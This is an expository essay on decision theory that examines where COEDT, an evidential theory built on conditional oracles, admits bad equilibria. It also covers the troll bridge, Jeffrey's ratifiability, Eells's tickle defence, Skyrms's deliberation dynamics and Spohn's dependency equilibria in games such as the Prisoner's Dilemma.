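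This agent does not have the five-and-ten problem in its original form, since no arbitrary completion stops it from taking the $10. It gets half of what it could have because it estimates the value of the better action from mistakes that never happen, and the definition lets us choose those mistakes. Taylor at first expected fully mixed distributions to protect agents that choose in several steps, but later added a correction that they sometimes do not. The original post also raises the question of what optimality results COEDT has for a single player. The example of the covered $10 rules out the simplest candidate, that COEDT always reaches the best equilibrium available to it.

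## Where does the repair fail?

COEDT, the version of evidential decision theory that uses conditional oracles, compares only two actions at a time. For three or more, *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* splits the agent into a chain of two-way choosers with the same utility. Each chooser either takes the next action or passes to the next chooser, and the last one picks between the two remaining actions. This chain can bring back bad equilibria that COEDT excludes when there are only two actions.

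### Five, ten and fifteen

Taylor illustrates the chain with bills of 5, 10 and 15 dollars and argues that the agent always takes the fifteen. Suppose the bills have utilities 0, 1/2 and 1, the first chooser can take the ten or pass, and the second can take the five or the fifteen. But the first chooser might expect the second to take the five, and so never pass. The second chooser's decision would then never matter, so the second chooser would have no reason to choose well.

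Fully mixed distributions remove part of this worry, because under them the first chooser sometimes passes. When it doesn't pass, the utility is 1/2 whatever the second chooser would have done. The expected utility is therefore an average of 1/2 and 1 if the second chooser picks the fifteen, and an average of 1/2 and 0 if it picks the five. So every correction makes the second chooser pick the fifteen.

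The first chooser also has to expect this. If the two choosers' mistakes are independent, passing is worth nearly 1 in distributions close to the equilibrium, so the first chooser passes and the agent gets $15. But COEDT does not require independent mistakes. If the second chooser nearly always picks the five in the rare draws where the first passes, passing looks worse than taking the ten, and the agent can still get only $10. If the bills are reordered so that the first chooser can take the fifteen, it does so whatever the mistakes are, because passing is never worth more than 1/2.

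### A threat with probability zero

Taylor later corrected the post with a counterexample that has the same three payoffs in a different order. The first chooser takes 0 or passes, and the second takes 1/2 or 1. The best plan is to pass and then take 1, but COEDT also permits an equilibrium in which the agent passes and then takes 1/2.

To see why, consider a fully mixed distribution in which the oracle's answers make the two choosers act as follows:

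| | Second picks 1/2 | Second picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First passes | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| First takes 0 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The second chooser picks 1 only 1 percent of the time, and in nine out of ten of those cases the first chooser takes 0. The oracle has an answer for the second chooser even when the first takes 0, so we can condition on either answer. The conditional expected utilities are:

- **First chooser:** taking 0 is worth 0, and passing is worth (98.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1)/99, or about 0.5005.
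- **Second chooser:** picking 1 is worth 0.1/1 = 0.1, and picking 1/2 is worth (98.9 × 1/2)/99, or about 0.4995.

The corrected oracle therefore makes the first chooser pass and the second pick 1/2, both with certainty. As the three small entries shrink towards zero in proportion, picking 1 is still worth 0.1 and the correction stays the same. The distributions converge to one in which the agent always passes and then takes 1/2, so this distribution leads to itself and COEDT accepts it.

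The second chooser turns down the 1 because picking it would be evidence that the first chooser has taken 0. The first chooser never takes 0 and would only lose by doing so. Taylor calls this an irrational threat, which affects the agent's choice even though its probability is zero.

The threat depends on correlation between the two choosers' actions. Suppose the first chooser takes 0 with probability α, independently of the second. Picking 1 is then worth 1 − α and picking 1/2 is worth (1 − α)/2. The first value is twice the second for any α below 1, so every correction picks 1 and the bad equilibrium disappears. For it to persist, the correlation must be strong enough that, in the limit, the first chooser takes 0 in at least half of the cases where the second picks 1.

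COEDT could exclude this threat by allowing only independent mistakes, as Selten did for players who make several decisions. The trembling hand reflective oracle in *mirix stanford report* has independent noise and would exclude it too. But this rule would keep the bad equilibrium in the example of the covered $10, where independent mistakes supported it and correlated mistakes removed it. COEDT would also lose one of its main attractions, because the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor shares its mistakes.

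### Removing the threat

Taylor suggested replacing the chain with queries that have more than two possible answers. A commenter on the post proposed a version in which the oracle receives a pair of machines for each action and returns the action with the highest conditional probability of success. A single program could then choose directly among 0, 1/2 and 1. Each action's value equals its number under every fully mixed distribution, so the agent would always take 1.

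Taylor did not construct this oracle, and nobody seems to have published a construction since. Later work on games between COEDT agents still uses the chain.

Even if the construction works, it helps only when the agent can make the whole choice at once. An agent that learns something between two decisions has to wait to make the second, and two separate agents with the same goal can't merge their choices into one query. Taylor therefore considered the threat a serious problem for multi-step decisions and for games in which all players receive the same payoff.

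A comment on *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT* compares the threat to the folk theorems about repeated games, which show that threats of punishment can sustain many outcomes, including some that are bad for everybody. The comment notes that the damage may be more limited here, because a COEDT agent that conditions on an action it never takes considers both cases where others punish it and cases where it is punishing somebody else. The punishments may therefore not all be as severe as possible at once.

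The same comment proposes a stronger condition on the agent's beliefs. Call an action strictly dominated if every outcome in which the agent takes it is worse than every outcome in which it doesn't. The beliefs must assign zero probability to any agent taking such an action, even conditional on other agents taking unexpected actions that are not strictly dominated. This would remove the threat, because taking 0 is strictly dominated for the first chooser and picking 1 is not strictly dominated for the second. Given that the second picks 1, the first would still have to pass, so picking 1 would be worth 1. The comment leaves open how to construct beliefs that meet the condition in general.

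### An agent that forgets

Research on imperfect recall studies bad equilibria between one agent's decisions without using oracles. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that forget what they knew or did earlier. An information set is a group of situations the agent cannot tell apart, and a plan gives the probability of each action in each information set.

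A plan is an EDT equilibrium if the agent cannot raise its expected utility by changing its action probabilities in a single information set while keeping the rest of the plan. The change applies every time the agent is in that information set, because an evidential agent treats its present choice as evidence of what it does whenever it faces the same situation, including times it has forgotten.

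The best plan is always an EDT equilibrium for a single agent, because changing one part of it can't improve it. But there can also be worse equilibria. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. It gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing left is an equilibrium, since changing either choice alone reduces the payoff from 1 to 0. This remains true however much we increase the payoff of 2, so an equilibrium can be worse than the best plan by any amount.

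The bad equilibrium survives because the two choices belong to different information sets. If an agent has only one information set, every EDT equilibrium is a best plan. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a driver who passes three exits that look the same and cannot remember how many they have already passed. Leaving at the third exit is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected utility is 6c²(1 − c). Its maximum is 8/9, at c = 2/3, which is the only EDT equilibrium.

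A causal agent can do much worse here. Under the paper's definition of a CDT equilibrium, a deviation at one exit leaves the driver's behavior at the other exits unchanged. A driver who always leaves at the first exit is in equilibrium with a payoff of 0, because continuing once would only lead to leaving at the second exit, which is also worth 0. Evidential reasoning therefore helps the agent coordinate with itself across repetitions of one situation, but not across two different situations.

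The equilibrium in which the forgetful agent always chooses left doesn't involve a threat. The agent is right that changing one choice alone would bring 0. COEDT also permits this equilibrium, since independent mistakes are enough to support it. COEDT permits the plan of passing and then taking 1/2, but Tewolde and colleagues' definition of an EDT equilibrium excludes it. They hold the first choice fixed while testing the second, so switching from 1/2 to 1 counts as an improvement.

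One way to find an approximate EDT equilibrium for a single agent is to improve the plan at one information set at a time until no such change helps by more than a small amount. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this process always ends, but if it starts with the plan of always choosing left, it ends there immediately. Finding the best plan is harder. Even deciding approximately whether some plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely. With several players, there may be no EDT equilibrium.

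### Mixtures and infinite sets

Taylor asks at the end of the post whether a mixture of two reflective CODs is always reflective. The chain is a counterexample. COEDT permits one equilibrium in which the agent passes and takes 1, and another in which it passes and takes 1/2. Suppose a coin flip decides which of the two distributions supplies the oracle. The first chooser still always passes, but the second now picks each amount half the time. Both of its options have well-defined values, 1 and 1/2, so a reflective COD would have to answer 1 for certain.

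Taylor's question about infinite sets of machines is harder. With infinitely many queries, there are uncountably many possible tables of answers, and no probability distribution can give all of them positive probability. So "fully mixed" would need a new definition, such as giving positive probability to every finite pattern of answers. The existence proof also uses Carathéodory's theorem, which applies only in finitely many dimensions. Taylor's proof would therefore need more than small changes, though infinite reflective CODs may still be possible.

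### The troll bridge

Taylor also asked whether a "troll bridge" problem could defeat COEDT. *Troll Bridge*, which credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and the bridge blowing up is worth −10.

In the version for evidential agents, the agent is certain of everything it can prove, and it plays chicken. If it gives an action probability zero, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility, and it doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent reasons as follows:

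1. Suppose S is provable and the agent crosses anyway. The agent is certain of S, so it cannot be crossing because crossing has the higher expected utility.
2. It must therefore be crossing because it gave crossing probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove S itself.
4. The agent is now certain that crossing would bring −10, so it stays where it is.

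The agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would leave it only 0.000001 worse off, and however small a probability it gives to its own logic being inconsistent. Yet if an agent crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would do nothing.

A commenter on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* accepts that the troll bridge is a problem for approaches that use playing chicken, one of the remedies for the five-and-ten problem. Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the agent also reasons logically, because the troll can count exploration as another dumb reason for crossing. An agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again.

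Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think refusing to cross is sane. One commenter argues that an agent which crosses only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea would first have to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out what a move leads to before judging whether it is insane. A player who starts by assuming that only a mad player would make the move, and would then play badly, may reject a good move for that reason alone. The commenter's point is fair for agents that act only on proof, but less convincing for an agent that uses probabilities, which could weigh a tiny risk against a gain of 10.

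COEDT doesn't play chicken or search for proofs, so the argument above does not apply to it directly. But COEDT in effect learns from an infinite sequence of agents that explore less and less, none of which is a COEDT agent. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT* suggests that an opponent might exploit the difference between these agents and a real COEDT agent, though the post does not construct an example.

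In a simple case, which works like the covered $10, the troll asks the oracle whether the agent crosses with probability above 1/1000 and blows up the bridge if the answer is no. Never crossing is then an equilibrium if the agent's mistakes are independent of the troll's, but so is always crossing. The troll can therefore keep a COEDT agent off the bridge, but unlike in the original problem, the agent's refusal isn't inevitable.

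A later proposal, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), tries to solve the original problem while keeping the agent certain of whatever it proves. It argues that the value an agent assigns to an action should equal the action's conditional expected utility, as in EDT, but that the agent should not compute one from the other. Suppose the agent assigns 10 to crossing and would keep that value even if it proved S. It would then cross despite the proof, for an ordinary reason, and the troll would not destroy the bridge. The second step of the argument fails, so the agent never proves S. Its conditional expectation for crossing can therefore also be 10, as the proposal requires.

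A troll could instead punish any agent whose two values would differ in this way. The post argues that such a troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by EDT, and since EDT agents don't cross either, no agent could cross safely and there would be no mistake to explain. The harder problem is to make the two values agree in practice without forcing them to agree after every proof. The post suggests that suitable constraints on learning might make them agree over time, but it does not construct an agent that learns this way.

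## Is a choice rational because it agrees with the agent's prediction of it?

Philosophers asked how an agent should treat a prediction of its own choice decades before anyone described a reflective oracle. Richard Jeffrey developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He later concluded from Newcomb's problem that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the right choice, and in the second edition (1983) he added a requirement meant to rule out the wrong ones.

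### Acts that remain best once chosen

*A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) quotes Jeffrey's advice to pick whatever looks best to "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Jeffrey called such an act ratifiable. An act passes this test if no other act looks better once you suppose that you have finally decided on it and update your beliefs about the world accordingly.

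Jeffrey gave no formula. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, supplies one. Let K stand for a state of the world that the agent cannot influence, and u(K, B) for the utility of act B in that state. On the supposition that the agent has decided on A, the value of B is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(K, B),

with the sum running over all states. A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. U(A | A) is simply the evidential value of A. The alternatives get different treatment, because the agent keeps the beliefs that go with A and imposes B on them, as a causal agent would.

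In Newcomb's problem, the agent expects taking both boxes to bring $1,000 more than taking one, whichever it has decided to do, so only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

The test therefore gives the causal answer, but it requires a causal judgment about which facts the agent cannot influence. Skyrms points out that an agent able to make this judgment could more simply maximize causal expected utility.

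### Knowing one's own motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to reach the causal answer without changing the evidential rule. In the usual test case, the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is still evidence of the lesion, so it seems an evidential agent who enjoys cigarettes should quit, even though quitting cannot remove the lesion.

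Eells's answer is known as the tickle defence. Suppose you feel a tickle exactly when the million is in Newcomb's opaque box. Once you have noticed the tickle, you learn nothing more about the box from your choice. Eells argued that a rational agent always has similar evidence, because a lesion can make such an agent smoke only through its beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of these. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) expresses the argument as P(smoke | T, lesion) = P(smoke | T, no lesion), which implies that P(lesion | T, smoke) = P(lesion | T, abstain). An agent that knows T therefore learns nothing about the lesion from its own choice.

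Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 90 percent of them crave cigarettes, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80 percent of people with the craving smoke, and 20 percent of people without the craving do. Smoking adds 1 to a person's utility, and having the lesion subtracts 10.

| What the agent knows | Lesion, if it smokes | Lesion, if it abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
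|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statistics | 0.74 | 0.26 | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| That it has the craving | 0.90 | 0.90 | −8 | −9 |

Noticing the craving is bad news, but afterwards smoking is better by exactly the pleasure it brings.

David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, but objected that a decision theory should also guide agents who don't quite know how strong their own desires are, or whose choices have other causes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. But Huttegger concedes that the defence can fail when the agent believes that a predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent chooses. This is a large concession, because such a predictor is what makes Newcomb's problem interesting.

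### Deliberation as a change of belief

Eells did not explain in detail how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms models deliberation as a process that produces this knowledge. The agent starts undecided, with a probability for each of its acts. It calculates each act's expected utility, shifts probability towards the better acts, revises its beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. It stops when the probabilities no longer change.

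The online calculator *Deliberation Dynamics* uses the following rule for each step:

1. Find the average expected utility of the acts, weighted by their current probabilities.
2. Give each act a score equal to the amount by which it beats this average, or 0 if it does not.
3. Multiply each act's probability by a constant k, add its score, and divide by k plus the sum of all the scores.

A larger k makes the agent change its mind more slowly.

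Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978, shows the process at work. Death's prediction is now an entry in an appointment book. In Khan's version survival is worth 10 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Let the book be right 99 percent of the time, wherever the man goes. If he flees with probability f, Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.01 + 0.98f. A causal agent that starts out 90 percent sure of fleeing, with k = 10, deliberates like this:

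| Step | Probability of fleeing | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.892 | 8.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 5.01 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 4.77 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| Limit | 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Khan's limit of 0.474 does not fit these payoffs. With k = 1 the agent overreacts, and the probability of fleeing eventually alternates forever between about 0.11 and 0.87. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that this can happen when deliberation happens in separate steps, but that continuous deliberation always settles in this problem.

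An evidential agent that keeps its conditional probabilities fixed values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9 at every step of deliberation, so it stays. The causal agent's estimate of 4.5 looks odd by comparison, because Death finds the man 99 times in 100 and an agent that flees 44.9 percent of the time gets about −0.35 on average. A causal theorist would answer that 4.5 is the expected value of each act if Death's location did not vary with the act.

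Skyrms also used the model to test the tickle defence. Suppose an evidential agent's choice gives it less evidence about the opaque box as it becomes surer what it will do. The agent moves towards taking one box until it is nearly certain to do so. By then the million is only 0.001 more probable given that it takes one box than given that it takes both. That difference is worth $1,000, exactly the amount in the transparent box, so deliberation stops with the agent "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the correlation fades as deliberation goes on, however undecided the agent still is. The agent then always ends up taking both boxes.

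Khan shows that Huttegger's repair does not carry over to Death in Damascus. The man's choice depends on the probability that Death is in Aleppo if he stays and the probability that Death is there if he flees. Staying and fleeing are equally good when these probabilities add up to 0.9. Here they are 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so staying looks better. If they approach each other at the same rate, their sum remains 1 and both end at 1/2. The man is then certain to stay, but removing the correlation has led him to think Death is as likely as not to be in Aleppo, which is badly wrong given that he knows the book is right 99 percent of the time.

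### Where deliberation should end

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Andy Egan's example of Johnny shows how a causal agent can violate this maxim. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he also thinks that 90 percent of people who would press are psychopaths, and that nobody who would refrain is one. Pressing is therefore worth −89 if he is sure that he will press, and 10 if he is sure that he won't. He is in equilibrium only if he gives pressing a probability of 10/99, which makes the probability that he is a psychopath 1/11 and the value of pressing 0.

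Arntzenius holds that a rational agent finishes deliberating with these equilibrium probabilities. He tentatively suggests that making a "mixed decision" consists only of having them. Decision theory would then assess only an agent's beliefs about its acts, not the acts themselves, a view he admits is "odd, to say the least".

James Joyce also wants the agent to deliberate until it reaches equilibrium, so that its choice uses all the available information, including what it learns by deliberating. But Joyce still assesses acts, and both acts have the same value in equilibrium, so the man in Damascus may take either. If the man has a suitable randomizing device, he may also let it decide, and using it with the equilibrium probabilities is the only ratifiable choice. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal depends on miscalculated expected utilities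 in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Huttegger reports that Armendt lets an agent stop deliberating before equilibrium if it has to.

Joyce's view fits better with the purpose of a decision theory, since the man has to be in one city or the other tomorrow. But it doesn't explain what determines which one he goes to. *Dicing with death* concludes that if deliberation can end in indecision, something other than deliberation must break the tie.

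### Deliberators and oracle agents

When an agent has a reflective oracle, the oracle breaks the tie. If Death consults the same oracle in a separate call, a causal agent with this oracle flees with probability 0.45, and Death cannot predict whether it will flee.

The philosophers' equilibria and the oracle's also differ in how the agent values an act it does not take:

| | Value of the act not taken | How the agent comes to be in equilibrium |
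|---|---|---|
| Ratifiable act | Imposed, with the beliefs that go with the chosen act held fixed | It tests each act in turn |
| Skyrms's causal deliberator | Imposed, with its current beliefs about the state held fixed | It adjusts its beliefs step by step |
| EDT with an ordinary reflective oracle | Conditional on the act, or arbitrary if the act has probability zero | The oracle's answers are consistent from the start |
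| COEDT | Conditional on the act, in distributions close to the equilibrium | The oracle's answers are consistent from the start |

Holding beliefs fixed removes the bad equilibrium of the five-and-ten problem. An agent that has decided to take the five still believes that a ten is on the table, and imposing the other choice would give it $10. Taking the five is therefore not ratifiable, even though an evidential agent with an ordinary reflective oracle can correctly predict that it will take the five. The ratifiability test helps less with the covered $10. If the agent never lifts the cover, the forecast is "no" and there is nothing underneath, so taking the $5 is ratifiable.

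The tickle defence also has a counterpart among oracle agents. With an ordinary reflective oracle, a copy's call is independent of the agent's. An agent that knows the probability of each of its acts therefore learns nothing about the copy from its own choice, provided both acts have positive probability. Its knowledge of the probabilities corresponds to Eells's T. In COEDT, all machines share one randomly drawn table of answers. The agent may know the distribution without knowing which table was drawn. Its act is evidence about the table, which is why a COEDT agent takes one box. Huttegger concedes that the tickle defence fails for hidden factors of this kind.

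A deliberator has to reach its equilibrium by gradual adjustment, so its starting point affects where it ends up, and it will rarely end up in an unstable equilibrium, one that small changes destroy. An oracle agent can be in an unstable equilibrium without having approached it. Arntzenius's view is close to the oracle picture. He holds that an ideally rational agent never has the wrong probabilities, so it is always in equilibrium, and that describing a gradual adjustment only helps us see that an equilibrium exists.

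### Several ratifiable acts, or none

In Skyrms's Nice Demon problem, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and rewards the agent only if it does what was predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon is right. Both acts are ratifiable, because an agent that had decided on either one would get nothing by switching. If a causal agent starts out 90 percent sure that it will choose the first act, that act has an expected value of 0.9 and the second has 0.2, so deliberation makes the agent certain of the first and it gets 1. If its initial probability for the first act had been below 2/3, it would have ended up choosing the second and getting 2.

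An agent could use several rules to choose between the ratifiable acts. Under one that Schwarz describes, the agent takes the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility. Given the agent's starting beliefs, this is still the first act. Arntzenius requires an ideally rational agent to be in the equilibrium with the highest utility, which gives the second act. This is the better result, but it comes from an extra condition and not from consistency. The condition also has no obvious extension to games, where, as Arntzenius notes, the best equilibrium for one player need not be the best for another.

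The Mean Demon instead punishes the agent for doing what the demon predicted, by 50 for the first act and 100 for the second, so neither act is ratifiable. Skyrms proves that an agent that knows it will maximize expected utility, and knows how it will break any ties, must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. So no agent facing the Mean Demon can know both. If it doesn't know how it will break ties, its only consistent belief gives the first act probability 2/3, which makes the expected utility of both acts −33.3. A reflective oracle avoids contradiction in the same way, because its answer isn't fixed when the probability it is asked about equals the threshold.

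Adding random choices to the list of acts often restores a ratifiable option. Skyrms replies that randomizing may make the agent worse off, or that the predictor may be able to foresee the outcome. Arntzenius's proof that an equilibrium exists uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so it requires the predictor's response to vary continuously with the agent's probabilities. Arntzenius defends this assumption by arguing that physical laws are probably continuous and that no continuous physical system could respond with a jump.

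Philosophers disagree about what to do when nothing is ratifiable. According to Halpern, Harper seems to think ratifiable acts are always appropriate. Skyrms thinks an agent that foresees the problem may as well take the act with the highest current expected utility and accept the regret. Rabinowicz once gave stability some weight but came to believe that it provides no reason for or against any option.

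The Nice Demon supports Rabinowicz on this point. An agent that settles on the first act has predicted itself correctly, but it would have been just as correct had it predicted and chosen the second. So the accuracy of its prediction cannot be what makes the first act worth choosing.

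## What can several evidential agents do in equilibrium?

When evidential agents play a game together, each can treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. They can therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where causal agents defect. But an equilibrium only requires that the agents' beliefs about how their choices are correlated fit their behaviour. In most games, many patterns of correlation meet this requirement, including some that leave everyone badly off.

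### Two proposals from 2015

Participants in the May 2015 workshop at Stanford defined an evidential equilibrium in terms of a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the players' actions. Each player chooses by the evidential rule. To avoid dividing by zero, they let other outcomes happen with a small probability ε and then took the limit as ε goes to zero.

Evidential agents can both cooperate in equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both prefer to cooperate, however small ε is. The agents can also play any Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices in it are independent.

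A commenter showed that the definition admits far too many outcomes. An outcome can be supported by finding, for each player, another outcome that is no better for them, and putting all of the small remaining probability on those outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a or b, and both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Ann chooses a and Bob chooses b, except that occasionally they both switch. Ann gets nothing whichever action she conditions on, so she has no reason to change, and the same is true of Bob. The definition therefore allows an equilibrium in which they never choose the same action.

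The workshop notes' author agreed that the definition was probably wrong and proposed a replacement, which allowed only fully mixed distributions in which every player maximizes conditional expected utility, and the limits of such distributions. The author soon doubted this version too.

The participants also used the term "joint Nash equilibrium" for what causal agents play when their shared oracle gives correlated answers. In such an equilibrium, every action a player takes with positive probability is a best reply to the overall distribution of the others' actions, including any correlation among them. For example, suppose Ann bets on whether Bob's and Carol's coins will match. If the oracle always gives Bob and Carol the same side, Ann bets on a match, even though each coin is fair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only joint Nash equilibrium is still mutual defection.

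### Dependency equilibria and correlated equilibria

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, had already defined an equilibrium for players who condition on their own actions. Let p be a joint distribution over Ann's and Bob's actions, and let u(a, b) be Ann's utility when she does a and Bob does b. If p is fully mixed, it is a dependency equilibrium when the following holds for any two of Ann's actions a and a′, with the sums running over Bob's actions, and the same holds for Bob:

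Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

Since we can swap a and a′, the two sides must be equal. In a fully mixed dependency equilibrium, each player is therefore indifferent between all their actions.

If p gives some actions probability zero, Spohn uses a sequence of fully mixed distributions that converges to p. The limit of the left side must be at least the limit of the right side for every action a that Ann takes with positive probability under p, and likewise for Bob.

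In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus extend the definition to any number of players. They also give an essentially equivalent version that replaces limits with a list of distributions. To condition on an event, the players use the first distribution on the list that gives the event a positive probability.

The economist Robert Aumann had introduced a better-known equilibrium for correlated choices in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from p and tells each player only their own part. Nobody can gain by disobeying:

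Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) · u(a′, b)

The right side now contains p(b | a) instead of p(b | a′). If the mediator tells Ann to do a, she keeps her beliefs about Bob given a when she considers a′. This is Jeffrey's ratifiability test, applied to every recommendation the mediator might make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann would gain by defecting whatever she believes about Bob, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

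### How much a dependency equilibrium allows

Spohn and his co-authors prove two general results about dependency equilibria. One is that no player can expect less than their security level, which is the most they can guarantee by choosing a single action, whatever the others do. This holds because one of the player's actions is worth at least that much under any beliefs.

Any combination of actions that is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Roughly, this is because we can put nearly all the probability on the better combination and let the rare exceptions follow the old equilibrium. A player who considers another action then expects no more than the old equilibrium offered. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a dependency equilibrium because it is better for both players than mutual defection, which is a Nash equilibrium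 and therefore a dependency equilibrium. Players who maximize conditional expected utility can therefore always reach a Pareto optimal outcome, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

But the agents can also end up with only their security levels. Spohn and colleagues find that it is a dependency equilibrium for Ann and Bob to fail to match with certainty, since each has a security level of 0.

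Meeting everyone's security level is not always enough, as this game shows:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| a₂ | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| a₃ | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

The actions a₁ and b₁ give both players their security level of 2. This outcome is an equilibrium only if every other action is worth 2 or less in the rare cases where a player takes it. If only one player departs, that player gets 3. If both do, they get 5 between them, so they can't both average 2 or less, and the outcome isn't an equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues make the same point with a game that has −1, −1 in two of the places where this one has 3, 3, but their example fails because the rare cases can include the outcomes worth −1, which makes departing unattractive.

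A typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but it can have infinitely many dependency equilibria. If n players have d₁, …, dₙ actions, a joint distribution over their actions has d₁ · … · dₙ − 1 free numbers. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) prove in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* that in a typical game the indifference conditions remove only d₁ + … + dₙ − n of them. For two players with two actions each, this leaves 3 − 2 = 1, so the fully mixed equilibria, if there are any, form a curve. It leaves 4 free numbers for three such players and 1,013 for ten.

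*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a compromise between independent choices and unrestricted correlation, in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on one another. Removing connections from the graph limits how the players can correlate their choices.

### Games between COEDT agents

When the COEDT agents of *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* play a game, they share one table of answers, so their choices can be correlated. Suppose that no two players send the same query. Then some reflective COD produces a given joint distribution with positive probability on every outcome if and only if, under that distribution, each player is indifferent between all their actions. The distributions that meet this condition are exactly Spohn's fully mixed dependency equilibria.

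**If the players are indifferent, a reflective COD exists.**

1. For every combination of actions, some table makes the players choose it. We can therefore choose probabilities for the answers to the players' queries that produce the required distribution.
2. Each player chooses through a chain of two-way choices. Since all the player's actions are worth the same, taking an action is always worth as much as passing to the next chooser. The oracle may therefore give any answer to the players' queries.
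3. The oracle's answers to all other queries have no effect on what the players do. We can let it make mistakes on these queries that shrink to zero, while the answers to the players' queries keep the required probabilities.
4. This gives a sequence of fully mixed CODs whose limit is a correction of every COD in the sequence. The limit therefore leads to itself, so it is reflective.

**If a player is not indifferent, no reflective COD exists.**

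1. Start with the last chooser in that player's chain and work backwards to the first choice between two options with different values.
2. Both options have positive probability, so their values are well defined and the oracle must recommend the better one with certainty.
3. The player then never takes the worse option, so some outcomes have probability zero, which contradicts the assumption.

When some outcomes have probability zero, COEDT can be stricter than Spohn's definition. Suppose Ann almost always chooses a and Bob almost always chooses b, so they rarely match. Because Ann rarely chooses b, even a tiny probability that both choose b can mean a large probability of matching conditional on her choosing b. She therefore prefers a only if it is far less likely that both choose b than that both choose a. By the same reasoning, Bob prefers b only if it is far less likely that both choose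 a than that both choose b. These conditions contradict each other, so COEDT excludes the equilibrium in which Ann is certain to choose a and Bob is certain to choose b.

Spohn's definition permits this because it compares only the actions' values in the limit, where both can be 0. Spohn and colleagues note that an action can be worse than another at every step and equal to it only in the limit, and they suggest that one might want to exclude such cases.

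### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Let each of the two outcomes in which only one player defects have probability 0.01, let mutual defection have probability 0.0104, and let the players cooperate otherwise, with probability 0.9696. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, Ann's actions have these values:

- Cooperating: 2 × 0.9696 / 0.9796, or about 1.98.
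- Defecting: (3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.0104) / 0.0204, or about 1.98.

By symmetry, Bob is indifferent too, up to a small rounding error, so some reflective COD produces this pattern.

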